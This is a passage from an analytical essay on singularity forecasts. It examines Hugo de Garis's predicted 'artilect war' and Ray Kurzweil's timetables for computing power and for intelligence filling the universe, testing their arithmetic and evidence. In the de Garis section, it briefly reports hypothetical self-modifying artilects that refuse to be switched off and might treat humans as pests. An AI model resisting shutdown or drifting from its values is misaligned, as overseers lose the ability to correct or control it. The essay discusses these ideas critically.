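### The Cosmists' "big picture"

Some of the arguments de Garis lists for the Cosmists are predictions. He says that people are too curious to leave artilects unbuilt and that the robot industry will become too large to stop. He adds that neither the United States nor China can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots. Like Vinge's argument about competition, these predictions could all be true even if building artilects were a terrible idea.

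The "big picture" argument is meant to justify building artilects. Humans live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has, by De Garis's figure, a trillion trillion stars. Artilects could be immortal, and could travel through that universe, understand it and reshape it. The Cosmists say that human concerns are trivial by comparison, and that even human extinction would be a minor event on an insignificant planet. De Garis thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if people chose never to build artilects.

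In Moravec's account, robots spread through space because they compete, whether or not humans want them to. De Garis thought people might want this expansion badly enough to risk everyone's life for it, but he wrote less about the expansion itself. In 1990 he suggested that artilects would experiment on themselves by making altered copies. If the copies refused to let anyone switch them off, the growing population might have to migrate into space for resources. The artilects might also leave to search for other ultraintelligent beings. He gave no speeds or dates for this migration.

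In the 2001 manuscript, Cosmists consider one artilect "worth" a trillion trillion human beings, which is also the ratio between the bit rates of De Garis's hand-held device and the brain. He never explains why worth should rise in proportion to switching speed. At that valuation, a Cosmist who simply multiplied worth by probability would accept the certain extinction of all six billion people then alive in exchange for a one in a hundred trillion chance of a single artilect.

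De Garis makes the case more persuasively with a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago, when bacteria are the only life. The alien alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular creatures, which means there will be no plants, no people and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether that would be a tragedy, and points out that the rise of multicellular life was "no picnic for the bacteria". Artilects might likewise create things whose value people are too limited to recognize.

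Most readers will probably agree that the alien did something terrible, but they already know and love what came after the bacteria. Nobody knows what artilects would make, and artilects might be as dull as Bostrom's builders of park benches. Multicellular creatures also didn't wipe out the bacteria. They ate a great many, but bacteria still live almost everywhere on Earth, so the story supports making room for a new form of life better than it supports accepting the extinction of the old one.

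The "big picture" also gives no reason to hurry. Crossing the galaxy takes so long that a Cosmist loses very little by waiting a century or two to find out whether anyone can make artilects safe. And if intelligence is rare, the size of the universe is a reason to be more careful with the Earth, since an accident here could leave the universe with no one to understand it.

### Terrans and Cyborgs

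The Terrans mainly fear that artilects will come to see people as pests. De Garis compares this to a person swatting a mosquito without stopping to admire how intricate it is. He does not claim that artilects would kill people, but his Terrans argue that nobody could be sure they wouldn't, and that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them.

De Garis had defended this uncertainty in 1990. He argued that a machine that modifies itself by trial and error might alter its own "moral circuits", so its builders could not count on it staying kind even if they made it kind at first. He considered Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics unsuitable for artilects for the same reason. His objection is fair for machines that change themselves at random, but a machine that understood its own design might be able to check each change against its existing values. De Garis doubted,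 however, that it could judge changes to the top level of its design.

The Terrans conclude that killing a few million Cosmists would be better than risking billions of lives. If only the six billion people now alive count, killing five million saves more lives than it takes, on average, only if it removes more than a 1 in 1,200 chance of extinction. If the attack starts a war that kills three billion, it would have to remove more than a 50 percent chance. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds, but the Terrans' argument still depends heavily on a quick victory, and de Garis expected the Cosmists to see the attack coming.

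The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding artificial components to their brains. They appear in the 2001 manuscript as people who hope to avoid the conflict, and in the 2008 paper as a third camp. Some of them reason that if everyone becomes an artilect, nobody will be left to fight. De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate.

De Garis illustrates the Terrans' reaction with a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her baby's brain. The computer has trillions of times the brain's capacity, so only about a trillionth of the child's thinking is still human. To a Terran, she has killed her baby and replaced it with an "artilect in human disguise". De Garis was inconsistent about these multiples. His assumptions about atoms imply that a grain of sugar would exceed the brain by a factor of about 10¹⁸, but in Vice's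 *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis* he gives a grain of sand "a factor of a billion or something". Any of these multiples would make the child's human share tiny if only capacity mattered, but a person with a very powerful calculator attached could still be the same person.

### How the war begins

De Garis expected the conflict to start with household robots that get noticeably more intelligent with every model. In his scenario, people begin to ask how intelligent the robots will get. Political parties form around the three camps, and the debate gets angrier as the gap between robot and human intelligence narrows. Then somebody assassinates the head of a company that builds artificial brains, and others set fire to robot factories.

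The Terrans can defeat the Cosmists only while both sides are human, before the Cosmists have artilects or the Cyborgs have become them. Waiting therefore makes a Terran victory less likely, though it might also show that the artilects are harmless. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists have followed the Terrans' reasoning and prepared their own weapons, and the war begins.

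Earlier versions took place partly in space. In 1990, de Garis considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but thought some Terran politicians would object that the artilects might come back. In Finney's summary of the *Wired* interview, the Cosmists flee into space to build artilects, and the Terrans follow to destroy them.

De Garis also changed the role he gave to a world government. In 1990, he argued that the artilect question was reason enough to establish one within a generation, since it could enforce a ban. By 2008, he expected a global government by mid-century, but treated it only as something for the Terrans to capture. He does not explain why that government would fail to regulate artilects by ordinary means before anyone attempted a coup. If it could inspect laboratories and limit what they build, the Terrans would have much less reason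 to strike first.

The deadline logic is the strongest part of the scenario because it requires only that each side expect to be weaker or dead later, not that either be hateful or mad. But for the war to happen, machines must also approach human intelligence, the public must divide into hostile camps, the dispute must turn violent, a world government must exist, the Terrans must capture it, and the Cosmists must be able to fight back. If each of these six steps had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26 percent. De Garis called the war "almost certain" in 2001. In the 2008 paper, he variously writes that it will happen, that it is likely, and that it may happen.

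### From three wars to billions of deaths

De Garis estimates how many people the war would kill by extending a graph of deaths in earlier wars. He gives one million deaths for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War, and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If the Second World War killed 75 million, the midpoint of his range, the toll doubled about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945. At that rate, a war in 2080 would kill 6.6 billion people, and a war in 2100 would kill about 13 billion, probably more than the world's population at the time.

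This is very little data. The graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864. By common estimates, it killed at least 20 million people, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. On a line drawn from that rebellion to the Second World War, the death toll doubles only about every 42 years and reaches roughly 700 million in 2080.

De Garis's own trend line for war deaths had also failed by the time he published it. It implies that a major war in 2008 would have killed about 600 million people, yet no war since 1945 has killed even a tenth as many as the Second World War. A defender could say that no war since then has been "major" in his sense, but nuclear weapons may be part of the reason. If so, more destructive weapons would make major wars rarer as well as deadlier.

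His supporting figures were imprecise too. In his 2001 essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he says that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, but in the 2008 paper he says 300 million.

Billions of deaths are still conceivable, since a full nuclear war might cause them without any artilects. De Garis describes "gigadeath", his word for killing on this scale, as typical of any major war in the late twenty-first century. Gigadeath is therefore an estimate of how bad such a war would be, and the graph is not evidence about whether people will fight one over artilects.

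### The audience votes

De Garis's evidence that people will divide over artilects comes from his lectures. At the end, he asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out by them. He had expected about 10 percent to say yes, but he reports that the votes split around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

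De Garis gives no audience sizes, dates or individual counts, and he reports the same three ratios in 2001 and 2008. If each audience had about 100 people, one would expect results between 40 and 60 percent by chance from an evenly divided population. So the votes could reflect a real and stable split among people who go to lectures on artificial brains. Those people had also just spent about an hour listening to a speaker who found the prospect of artilects magnificent, and raising a hand had no consequences for them.

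De Garis adds that most people, like him, are "highly ambivalent" about artilects. This makes a war seem less likely, because an ambivalent audience would probably be much more willing to compromise than one divided into two hostile camps, even if both voted 50/50.

### Critics and the religious reading

De Garis quotes an email from the philosopher Peter Singer, whom he had asked to write a book on the ethics of artilects. Singer was unsure whether De Garis was closer to a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". According to Fandom's *Hugo de Garis*, a wiki article, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissed the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". The article also quotes Kevin Warwick, who studies links between people and machines, as calling it a "hellish nightmare" of the kind in the *Terminator* films. None of these reactions is an argument against the deadline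 logic.

In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out that de Garis contradicted himself by building brains while warning that brain building might destroy the world. De Garis freely admitted this, writing that he was a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. He defended his work by saying that near-human intelligence was still decades away and that robots could do a lot of good in the meantime. But he also argued that the industry would get harder to stop as it grew. If so, the best time to stop it was in its early years, and he continued his own research through some of them.

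Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, reads the scenario as part of a wider religious pattern. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies that can live there. He finds the same features in popular robotics books. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he treats Moravec's and Kurzweil's books as the main texts and de Garis's 2005 book as a supporting one. He cites de Garis for the claims that biological minds can never match future machines and that the rise of such machines may be inherent in the laws of physics.

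The Cyborgs fit this pattern well, since they want to escape their human limits and "become gods". The Cosmists fit it less well because they build gods that may kill them, rather than becoming gods themselves. In the ancient apocalypses, good is certain to defeat evil, whereas de Garis wrote that he lay awake looking for a realistic way to avoid the war and never found one.

De Garis had said much of this about himself before Geraci did. He called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and wrote that the prospect of building godlike creatures filled him with religious awe. Syed Mustafa Ali argues in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* that Geraci's approach has shortcomings that show up once race is considered together with religion. Geraci is interested in how religious ideas shape public debate and funding, whether or not the predictions come true. His reading may explain why people find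 artilects compelling, but the forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show that it is wrong.

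## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's timetable from human-level machines to a universe that "wakes up"

De Garis's Cyborgs hoped to avoid the war he predicted by becoming artilects themselves. Ray Kurzweil expected most of humanity to do roughly the same, gradually and without a war. Kurzweil had invented electronic keyboards and reading machines for the blind, and he first charted technology trends to time his products. He later developed this work into a theory of history, and then into a forecast for the universe.

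In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the computing power of one human brain by 2019 and of about a thousand brains by 2029. Near the end of the book, he discussed the debate among physicists over whether the universe would collapse or expand forever. He wrote that its fate was "a decision yet to be made", which intelligent beings would consider when the time was right.

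Kurzweil expanded on this in *The technology of universal intelligence*, a 2003 interview with the magazine What Is Enlightenment? He complained that cosmologists never give intelligence any role in the future of the universe. He expected that a civilization that had spread everywhere would see where gravity and the other forces were taking the universe and choose a different course. He did not explain how it would move galaxies. It would first have to reach them, which would require growth on an unprecedented scale, and in much of his next book he argues that such growth is normal.

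### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, treats biological evolution and technology as a single process that keeps improving its own tools. DNA gave evolution a way to record what had worked. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were using computers to work out many of the details of new ones. As computing gets cheaper, people also buy more of it and companies spend more on improving it, so it improves at an increasing rate.

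Any one method improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil calls each method a paradigm and argues that the exponential trend continues because another paradigm takes over. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He notes that the replacement is usually already used in some small market before the old method fails, as transistors were in portable radios around 1960. He expected flat chips to reach their limit before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to follow.

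Kurzweil says that "order", by which he means information that fits a purpose, grows in all these cases. He admits that order is hard to measure because each case needs its own test of success, such as survival for an animal or sales for a product. The law is therefore much more precise for computers, which have an agreed unit of measurement, than for evolution as a whole, and data on computer prices can't show that biological evolution followed the same law.

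In an appendix, Kurzweil derives the growth of computing from two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give ordinary exponential growth:

W = W₀ e^(at)

Here W₀ is the starting value, t is time and a is a constant, so the doubling time never changes. He then adds the money. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, at a rate c, the result is double-exponential growth:

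W = W₀ exp[(b/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The constant b is the growth rate at the start. In this case the doubling time keeps shrinking.

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and double once in the first decade. One keeps doubling once a decade and reaches 32 after fifty years. The other doubles twice in the second decade, four times in the third, eight times in the fourth and sixteen times in the fifth. After fifty years it has doubled 31 times and reached about 2.1 billion.

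Both formulas assume that knowledge never gets harder to find. The first is the case φ = 1 in the simple growth model from Sandberg's overview. In that case, a quantity that starts out growing at 2 percent a year becomes nearly 500 million times as large in a thousand years. If φ is ½ instead, because the easy discoveries come first, it becomes 121 times as large. Kurzweil rejects values of φ above 1, which lead to infinity, because matter and energy are finite. He spends less time on the possibility that φ is below 1.

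### Forty-nine machines and a curve

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, showing how much computing each would provide per $1,000 after inflation. The figures rise from about 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or one calculation every 28 hours, to about 10⁸ per second, a 10¹³-fold improvement, or 43 doublings. He says the doubling time fell from three years at the start of the century to two in the middle and about one by the end.

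The curve he fits to these machines works out as

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of cps that $1,000 buys. It matches the starting point in 1900, but by 2004 it is already running ahead of a computer he describes elsewhere in the book. His $2,000 notebook from that year carried out about 2 billion instructions a second, or 10⁹ for each $1,000. The curve gives about 27 times as much. The notebook may not have been the best value on the market, but the gap is a reason for caution about a formula that he extends by another century.

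By 2100 the curve reaches about 10⁵⁸ cps for $1,000, and Kurzweil projects 10⁶⁰ for the whole civilization of 2099. But he also cites an estimate by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and only if all its mass turns into energy inside the computer, much as in a thermonuclear explosion. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2090, and by 2100 it would have to buy more than 40,000 tonnes of such matter. Kurzweil hopes that computing with subatomic particles may raise this limit, but he concedes that nobody understands matter at the smallest of these scales well enough to propose a design.

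### The six epochs

The computer graph covers a hundred years. To connect it to the rest of history, Kurzweil defines each of his six epochs by where the most advanced information is stored. *The Six Epochs* gives the sequence as follows.

| Epoch | What carries the information | What starts the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds begin to copy themselves, and DNA evolves |
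| 2. Biology | DNA | Evolution produces animals with brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells | Humans combine abstract thought with an opposable thumb and make tools |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines working as one system | Intelligence, by now mostly nonbiological, spreads beyond the Earth |
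| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy arranged for computation | Nothing further |

Kurzweil says each epoch uses the information processing of the one before it to build something new, a mechanism he calls "indirection." DNA built brains, which then built computers. In this scheme, the intelligence that fills the universe descends from human beings, and he insists that it will still be a human civilization.

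Each earlier transition introduces a new carrier of information, whereas in the sixth epoch the carrier from the fifth mostly spreads. Brains and tools are evidence that new carriers can arise, but they provide little evidence about whether the latest one will convert the galaxy. The first four epochs are also history and the last two are forecasts, so putting all six in one sequence makes the forecasts look better supported than they are.

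### How he gets to 2029, 2045 and 2099

Kurzweil's date for human-level machines depends on how much computing a brain does. He starts with Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second (cps) for the whole brain, extrapolated from the retina. Lloyd Watts, who models hearing in software, estimated that locating sounds takes 10¹¹ cps. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1 percent of its neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needed about 10⁴ cps per neuron, or 10¹⁵ cps for the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ cps to be safe. Copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹ cps.

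Kurzweil predicts that supercomputers will reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s. His main graph gives 2025 for a $1,000 computer and his appendix gives 2023, but he settles on about 2020 because specialized chips and idle computers on the Internet could bring the date forward. These dates extend a trend based on a century of measurements only a short way into the future.

Human-level machines also need software, and Kurzweil allows about ten more years for it. He expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s. In 2002 he had already bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029. His evidence is that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.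 But sharper scans don't by themselves explain how the brain reasons, and he has no graph showing progress in understanding that.

The year 2045 comes from hardware again. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing:

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ cps

Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ cps each total 10²⁶ cps, so the computers built in that one year would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity. He considers this change profound enough to count as the singularity. The threshold of a billion is arbitrary, however. On his fitted curve, a threshold of a million would come about seven years earlier and one of a trillion about six years later. In the appendix, he also estimates that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps in 2049, four years after the now-famous date of 2045.

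The date depends far more on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. If computing power per $1,000 starts at 10⁹ cps in 2004 and doubles every year, it reaches 10²⁶ cps in about 2060. Kurzweil also compares his notebook computer with the IBM machine he used as a student in 1967 and gets one doubling every 18.5 months, not counting improvements in memory and software. At that pace, computing power per $1,000 reaches 10²⁶ cps in about 2091.

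The same assumption explains why he worries little about errors in his estimate of the brain's power. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, he writes, the singularity comes about eight years later, and if it is a billion times too low, about 21 years later. With a steady doubling every two years, those delays would be 20 and 60 years. Vinge had feared that a brain ten billion times more powerful than computers might mean no singularity at all, but on Kurzweil's curve computers would close that gap in 26 years.

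Kurzweil predicts that at the end of the century people will be ready to fill the solar system with intelligence, using machines that copy themselves. He believes that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations a second without giving off much heat. At that rate, the 10⁶⁰ calculations a second he forecasts for 2099 would need 10¹⁸ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid about 90 kilometres across. The planets together have more than a billion times that mass, so 2099 would be an early stage of converting the solar system. This date does not come from a measured trend, since nobody had built a machine that could turn an asteroid into copies of itself. He thinks spreading beyond the solar system could take anywhere from hundreds to billions of years, depending on whether there is a way around the speed of light.

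### What it means for the universe to "wake up"

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil writes that the "dumb" matter of the universe will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". He points out that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10⁴² times a second, which in a loose sense is already an enormous amount of computation. The rock is dumb because these changes are random and do nothing useful. He estimates that a rock uses about one part in 10⁴² of its computing capacity, and a human brain about one part in 10²⁶. In one fairly exact sense, then, matter "wakes up" as this fraction rises towards one. He thinks the universe could reach about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

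In the book's dialogue with Bill Gates, Kurzweil also says that a universe saturated with intelligence will "wake up" and be conscious, and that this is about as close to God as he can imagine. Gates agrees that such an intelligence would be conscious but expects a different kind of consciousness, because computers can merge and people can't. Kurzweil replies that machines could merge and remain individuals at the same time.

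A few pages later, Kurzweil writes that "there exists no objective test that can conclusively determine" the presence of consciousness. Scientists can measure brain activity and behaviour, but not whether anyone is having an experience. He expects people to accept that machines are conscious, because the machines will make them laugh and cry and will get angry at anyone who doubts it. He calls this a political and psychological prediction, not a philosophical argument. So he believes the universe will be conscious, even though no measurement could confirm it.

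This matters to his argument because he also writes that a world with nobody to experience it may as well not exist. By that standard, 10⁹⁰ calculations a second would be worth no more than the rocks they replaced if they produced no experience.

Vinge had taken Searle's doubts about computer minds seriously. Searle argued that a man could answer questions in Chinese perfectly by following written rules, without understanding a word. Kurzweil replies that the man is only one component, like a single neuron, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the system can't understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether being that system feels like anything, which Kurzweil himself says nobody outside it could check.

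### Growth that levels off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, supplied some of Kurzweil's evidence but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis had gathered lists of major events since the Big Bang and grouped the events into 28 milestones. Kurzweil presents the shrinking gaps between the milestones as a sign of acceleration. In "Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change" (2002), Modis fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He repeated the criticism in "The Singularity Myth", a 2006 response to Kurzweil's book.

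The two kinds of curve are almost impossible to tell apart early on. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of one million, they reach 1,024 and about 1,023 after ten years. After twenty years the first has passed a million and the second is at about 512,000. After thirty years the first exceeds a billion and the second has leveled off just below its ceiling.

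Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth normally ends, as when rabbits multiply in a new habitat until they run short of resources. He replies that in computing a new paradigm has always taken over, and that the final limit, set by physics, is trillions of trillions of times above the present level. Both points are fair, but a distant limit doesn't guarantee that progress will continue towards it. Aircraft, for example, stopped getting faster far below the limit set by physics. The record contains only four changes of paradigm, which is encouraging but weak evidence for a law.

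Modis's curve is no more reliable as a forecast. It implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and 28 events are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### Who chooses the milestones?

*The Six Epochs* contains a graph that runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and shows the time between one event and the next falling along a nearly straight line. Anyone who compiles a list of great events is likely to remember more of the recent ones. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including two by Modis and others from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined lists produced a thicker line that ran in the same direction.

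Using fifteen lists rules out one compiler's quirk as the explanation, but not a bias that all the compilers share. If a historian chooses one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 100 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years. These gaps form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's kind of graph, whatever the events were. A Roman who made such a list would also have found history speeding up towards his own time.

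His figures for how fast people adopt inventions are better evidence because they compare similar things. The telephone took about half a century to reach significant use, and the mobile phone took about a decade, though it had the advantage that everybody already knew what a telephone was for. Kurzweil concludes from such cases that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and that progress in the twenty-first century will equal about 20,000 years at the rate of 2000. He gets that total by counting each decade at its final rate. Smooth growth would give about 14,800 years, though a year of progress is hard to define.

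### Understanding the brain

In 2011 Paul Allen, who had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might continue to improve, but argued that a singularity by 2045 would also need software as capable as a human mind. Building it would probably require a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain thinks. They expected this understanding to come slowly because, as scientists learn more about a natural system, they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. They called this the "complexity brake". Evolution has refined the brain's circuits individually, so an insight into one may not explain another.

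Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain can't be that complicated, because its design has to fit into the genome. He estimates in his book that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, or 30 to 100 million after compression. That is about a hundred million times less than the connections of an adult brain contain. Much of the brain must therefore consist of simple patterns repeated many times. The cerebellum, for example, has more than half of the brain's neurons, and its basic wiring pattern repeats billions of times.

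He also had a working example, a simulation by researchers in Texas of a piece of cerebellum with more than 10,000 neurons. They trained it as others had trained people and animals, by pairing a tone with a puff of air to the eye, and it learned to respond to the tone alone. When they removed parts of the simulation, it failed in much the same way as rabbits with damage in the same places.

The genome argument is good evidence that the brain has a compact recipe, but weaker evidence that people can work out what the recipe does. Kurzweil discusses cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change according to a simple rule, and quotes the physicist Edward Fredkin on why the only way to find out what some of them will do is to run them. Something similar could be true of a brain that grows from 100 million bytes and then learns from the world for twenty years. The Texas model,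 which learned to blink, had only about a ten-millionth of the brain's neurons.

Kurzweil's other reply was that software improves too. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of about 43,000. This is a strong counterexample to Vinge's half-serious law that software lags hopelessly behind hardware. But the programmers knew exactly what counted as a correct answer, and nobody can define thinking that precisely. Allen and Greaves's objection would also matter less if engineers could build an intelligent machine without copying the brain.

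### Energy instead of information

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) doubts that information is the right thing to measure. He considers it hard to define and harder to measure, and instead ranks systems by how much energy flows through each gram of them every second. He recalls that the *Boston Globe* had reviewed one of his books together with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* ten years earlier. He found Kurzweil's book speculative and did not examine the idea of a singularity until an editor's invitation made him.

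The Sun's energy flow rises from about 1 erg per second per gram as a young star to 120 as an old one (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). Plants and animals range from about 1,000 to 100,000. Human society has risen from about 10⁵ among early farmers to more than 10⁶ today, and jet aircraft reach about 3 × 10⁷. Chaisson sees one long rise in complexity with many turning points, and he is willing to call each of them a singularity. He finds it entirely reasonable that people might merge with machines or be replaced by them, but he considers this no more important than the appearance of life or of stars.

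His measure puts stars, animals and engines on one scale, which Kurzweil's "order" can't do, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. A brain of 1.4 kilograms that runs on 20 watts scores about 1.4 × 10⁵, so by this measure a jet aircraft is more than 200 times as complex as its pilot's brain. A computer's score also falls by half if engineers halve the energy it needs for the same work.

Even Kurzweil's ideal computer could use a lot of energy. Like de Garis's artilects, it would stay cool by not erasing information, but Kurzweil admits that it would have to erase some whenever it corrected an error. He gives one error in ten billion operations as an example. At that rate, a one-kilogram computer performing 10⁴² calculations a second would erase about 10³² bits a second and give off at least 300 billion watts of heat.

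## 2002 to 2013: Calculating how long it would take to fill the universe

Kurzweil expected people to be turning the solar system into computers by 2099. In a 2002 talk and again in his 2005 book, he also calculated how long the rest of the universe would take. Both times his answer was a few centuries, if somebody finds a way around the speed of light. If nobody does, his answer is billions of years.

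### Three hundred years

In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk published on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) said that computing capacity was growing at least a thousandfold every decade, or about one doubling a year. At that rate, capacity would grow by a factor of 10⁹⁰ in 300 years. Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Kurzweil concluded that human intelligence will saturate the universe within 300 years if the speed of light is no obstacle.

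The two numbers match, but one is a growth factor and the other is an amount of memory. It is a bit like hearing that a village has grown fiftyfold and concluding that everyone will fit on a fifty-seat bus. A proper estimate needs a starting point and a target in the same units. In the talk, Kurzweil puts all human brains together at 10²⁶ cps, and in the book he uses 10⁹⁰ cps as the capacity of the universe. At a thousandfold per decade, each factor of ten takes a third of a decade, so the time in years is

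t = (10/3) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting capacity and C is the target. Here C/C₀ is 10⁶⁴, which gives about 213 years. Starting from the computers of 2002, which he put at millions of times less than the brains, adds about 20 years. So 300 years is cautious on his own premise.

The estimate depends little on the universe's computing capacity. If the universe could compute ten billion times faster than he thought, filling it would take only 33 years longer. The pace of growth matters more, since one doubling every two years would stretch the 213 years to about 425. Even 425 years is very short on a cosmic scale. The main difficulty is sustaining any such pace once growth requires building computers in other galaxies.

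### What Lloyd calculated

The book credits Lloyd with the figure of 10⁹⁰ cps, but that is his number for bits. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), worked out the speed separately, from a rule of quantum mechanics that limits how fast a system can change from one distinct state to another:

operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

E is the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd assumed a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, a little less than one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, and a region that light could cross in ten billion years. The matter in that region has an energy of nearly 10⁶⁸ joules, which allows roughly 10¹⁰² operations a second. His total for the history of the universe is 10¹²⁰ operations, an average of a few times 10¹⁰² a second. Kurzweil therefore needed a figure between 10¹⁰² and 10¹⁰³ cps, at least a trillion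 times higher than the one he used.

Kurzweil describes the same method, down to the hydrogen atom, so he may have made an arithmetic error or confused the speed with the memory. His limit of 10⁸⁰ cps for the solar system also shows that something is wrong, because ten billion solar systems would already reach 10⁹⁰, and the Milky Way alone has well over a hundred billion stars. The mistake barely affects his date, since the formula gives 257 years for a target of 10¹⁰³ cps, which is still under 300.

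Lloyd counts every motion of every particle as computation, so in his sense most of the universe is "computing" its own behaviour. To store 10⁹⁰ bits, a civilization would have to turn all matter, including its own hardware, into radiation and use every particle of it. The universe was once full of radiation, and Lloyd points out that it then had little usable energy and hardly anything stayed solid. He expected humanity's computing power to remain far below these limits.

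### From the solar system to the universe in nine years

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil starts closer to home. He takes 10⁵⁰ cps as the most that a kilogram of matter could compute and multiplies it by the mass of the solar system, including the Sun:

10⁵⁰ cps per kilogram × 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms = 2 × 10⁸⁰ cps

He calls this a crude upper bound. With a twentieth of one percent of the matter, and computers that run cool at 10⁴² cps per kilogram, he gets 10⁶⁹ cps. That is also his projection for 2100, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10⁶⁰ cps and the world to spend a trillion dollars on computing. (Elsewhere in the book, 10⁶⁰ cps is the total for the whole civilization of 2099. The two figures differ by a factor of a billion, but on his curve that is only about eleven years of growth.)

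If spending stays at a trillion dollars, the curve Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers reaches the solar system's limit of 10⁸⁰ cps in about 2114 and his figure for the universe, 10⁹⁰ cps, in about 2123. Lloyd's higher figure moves the second date to 2134. Both dates agree with his statement that intelligence could fill the universe well before the end of the twenty-second century. But they leave only nine or twenty years to expand from the solar system to the whole universe, and in nine years light from the Sun passes only about a dozen stars.

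The curve goes wrong here because most of the progress it records is inward growth. Kurzweil distinguishes growing inward, by packing more computation into each kilogram, from growing outward, by using more kilograms. He says the number of chips in the world was growing by only 8.3 percent a year, which doubles it every 8.7 years. Once a kilogram of matter can compute no faster, only outward growth remains. At 8.3 percent a year, going from 10⁸⁰ to 10¹⁰³ cps would take about 660 years, even if nothing limited how fast machines could travel. Kurzweil expects outward growth to speed up a lot when inward growth runs out, but the historical curve is no evidence for that.

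Inward growth may also stop sooner than Kurzweil assumes. He cites a design by Anders Sandberg for a computer called Zeus, a ball of diamond-like carbon with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It would perform about 10⁶¹ cps, or 10³⁶ per kilogram, a millionth of the figure for Kurzweil's cool computer. At that rate per kilogram, the 10⁶⁹ cps he projects for 2100 would need as much matter as 500 Suns. The main constraint on Sandberg's design is erasing information, because Zeus can erase only one bit for about every 4 × 10²⁸ operations.

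Kurzweil answers that nobody should judge these limits by today's engineering. He argues that a civilization with 10⁴² cps per kilogram will probably work out how to get 10⁴³, then 10⁴⁴, and so on. That could be right, but the same argument would apply at every step, however hard the next one is, so it can't be used to predict where progress will stop.

### Growth at the speed of light

A civilization that has used up its local matter can grow only with the cube of time (t³), even if it expands at the speed of light. There is about one star for every 250 cubic light-years near the Sun, so after 200 years it has reached

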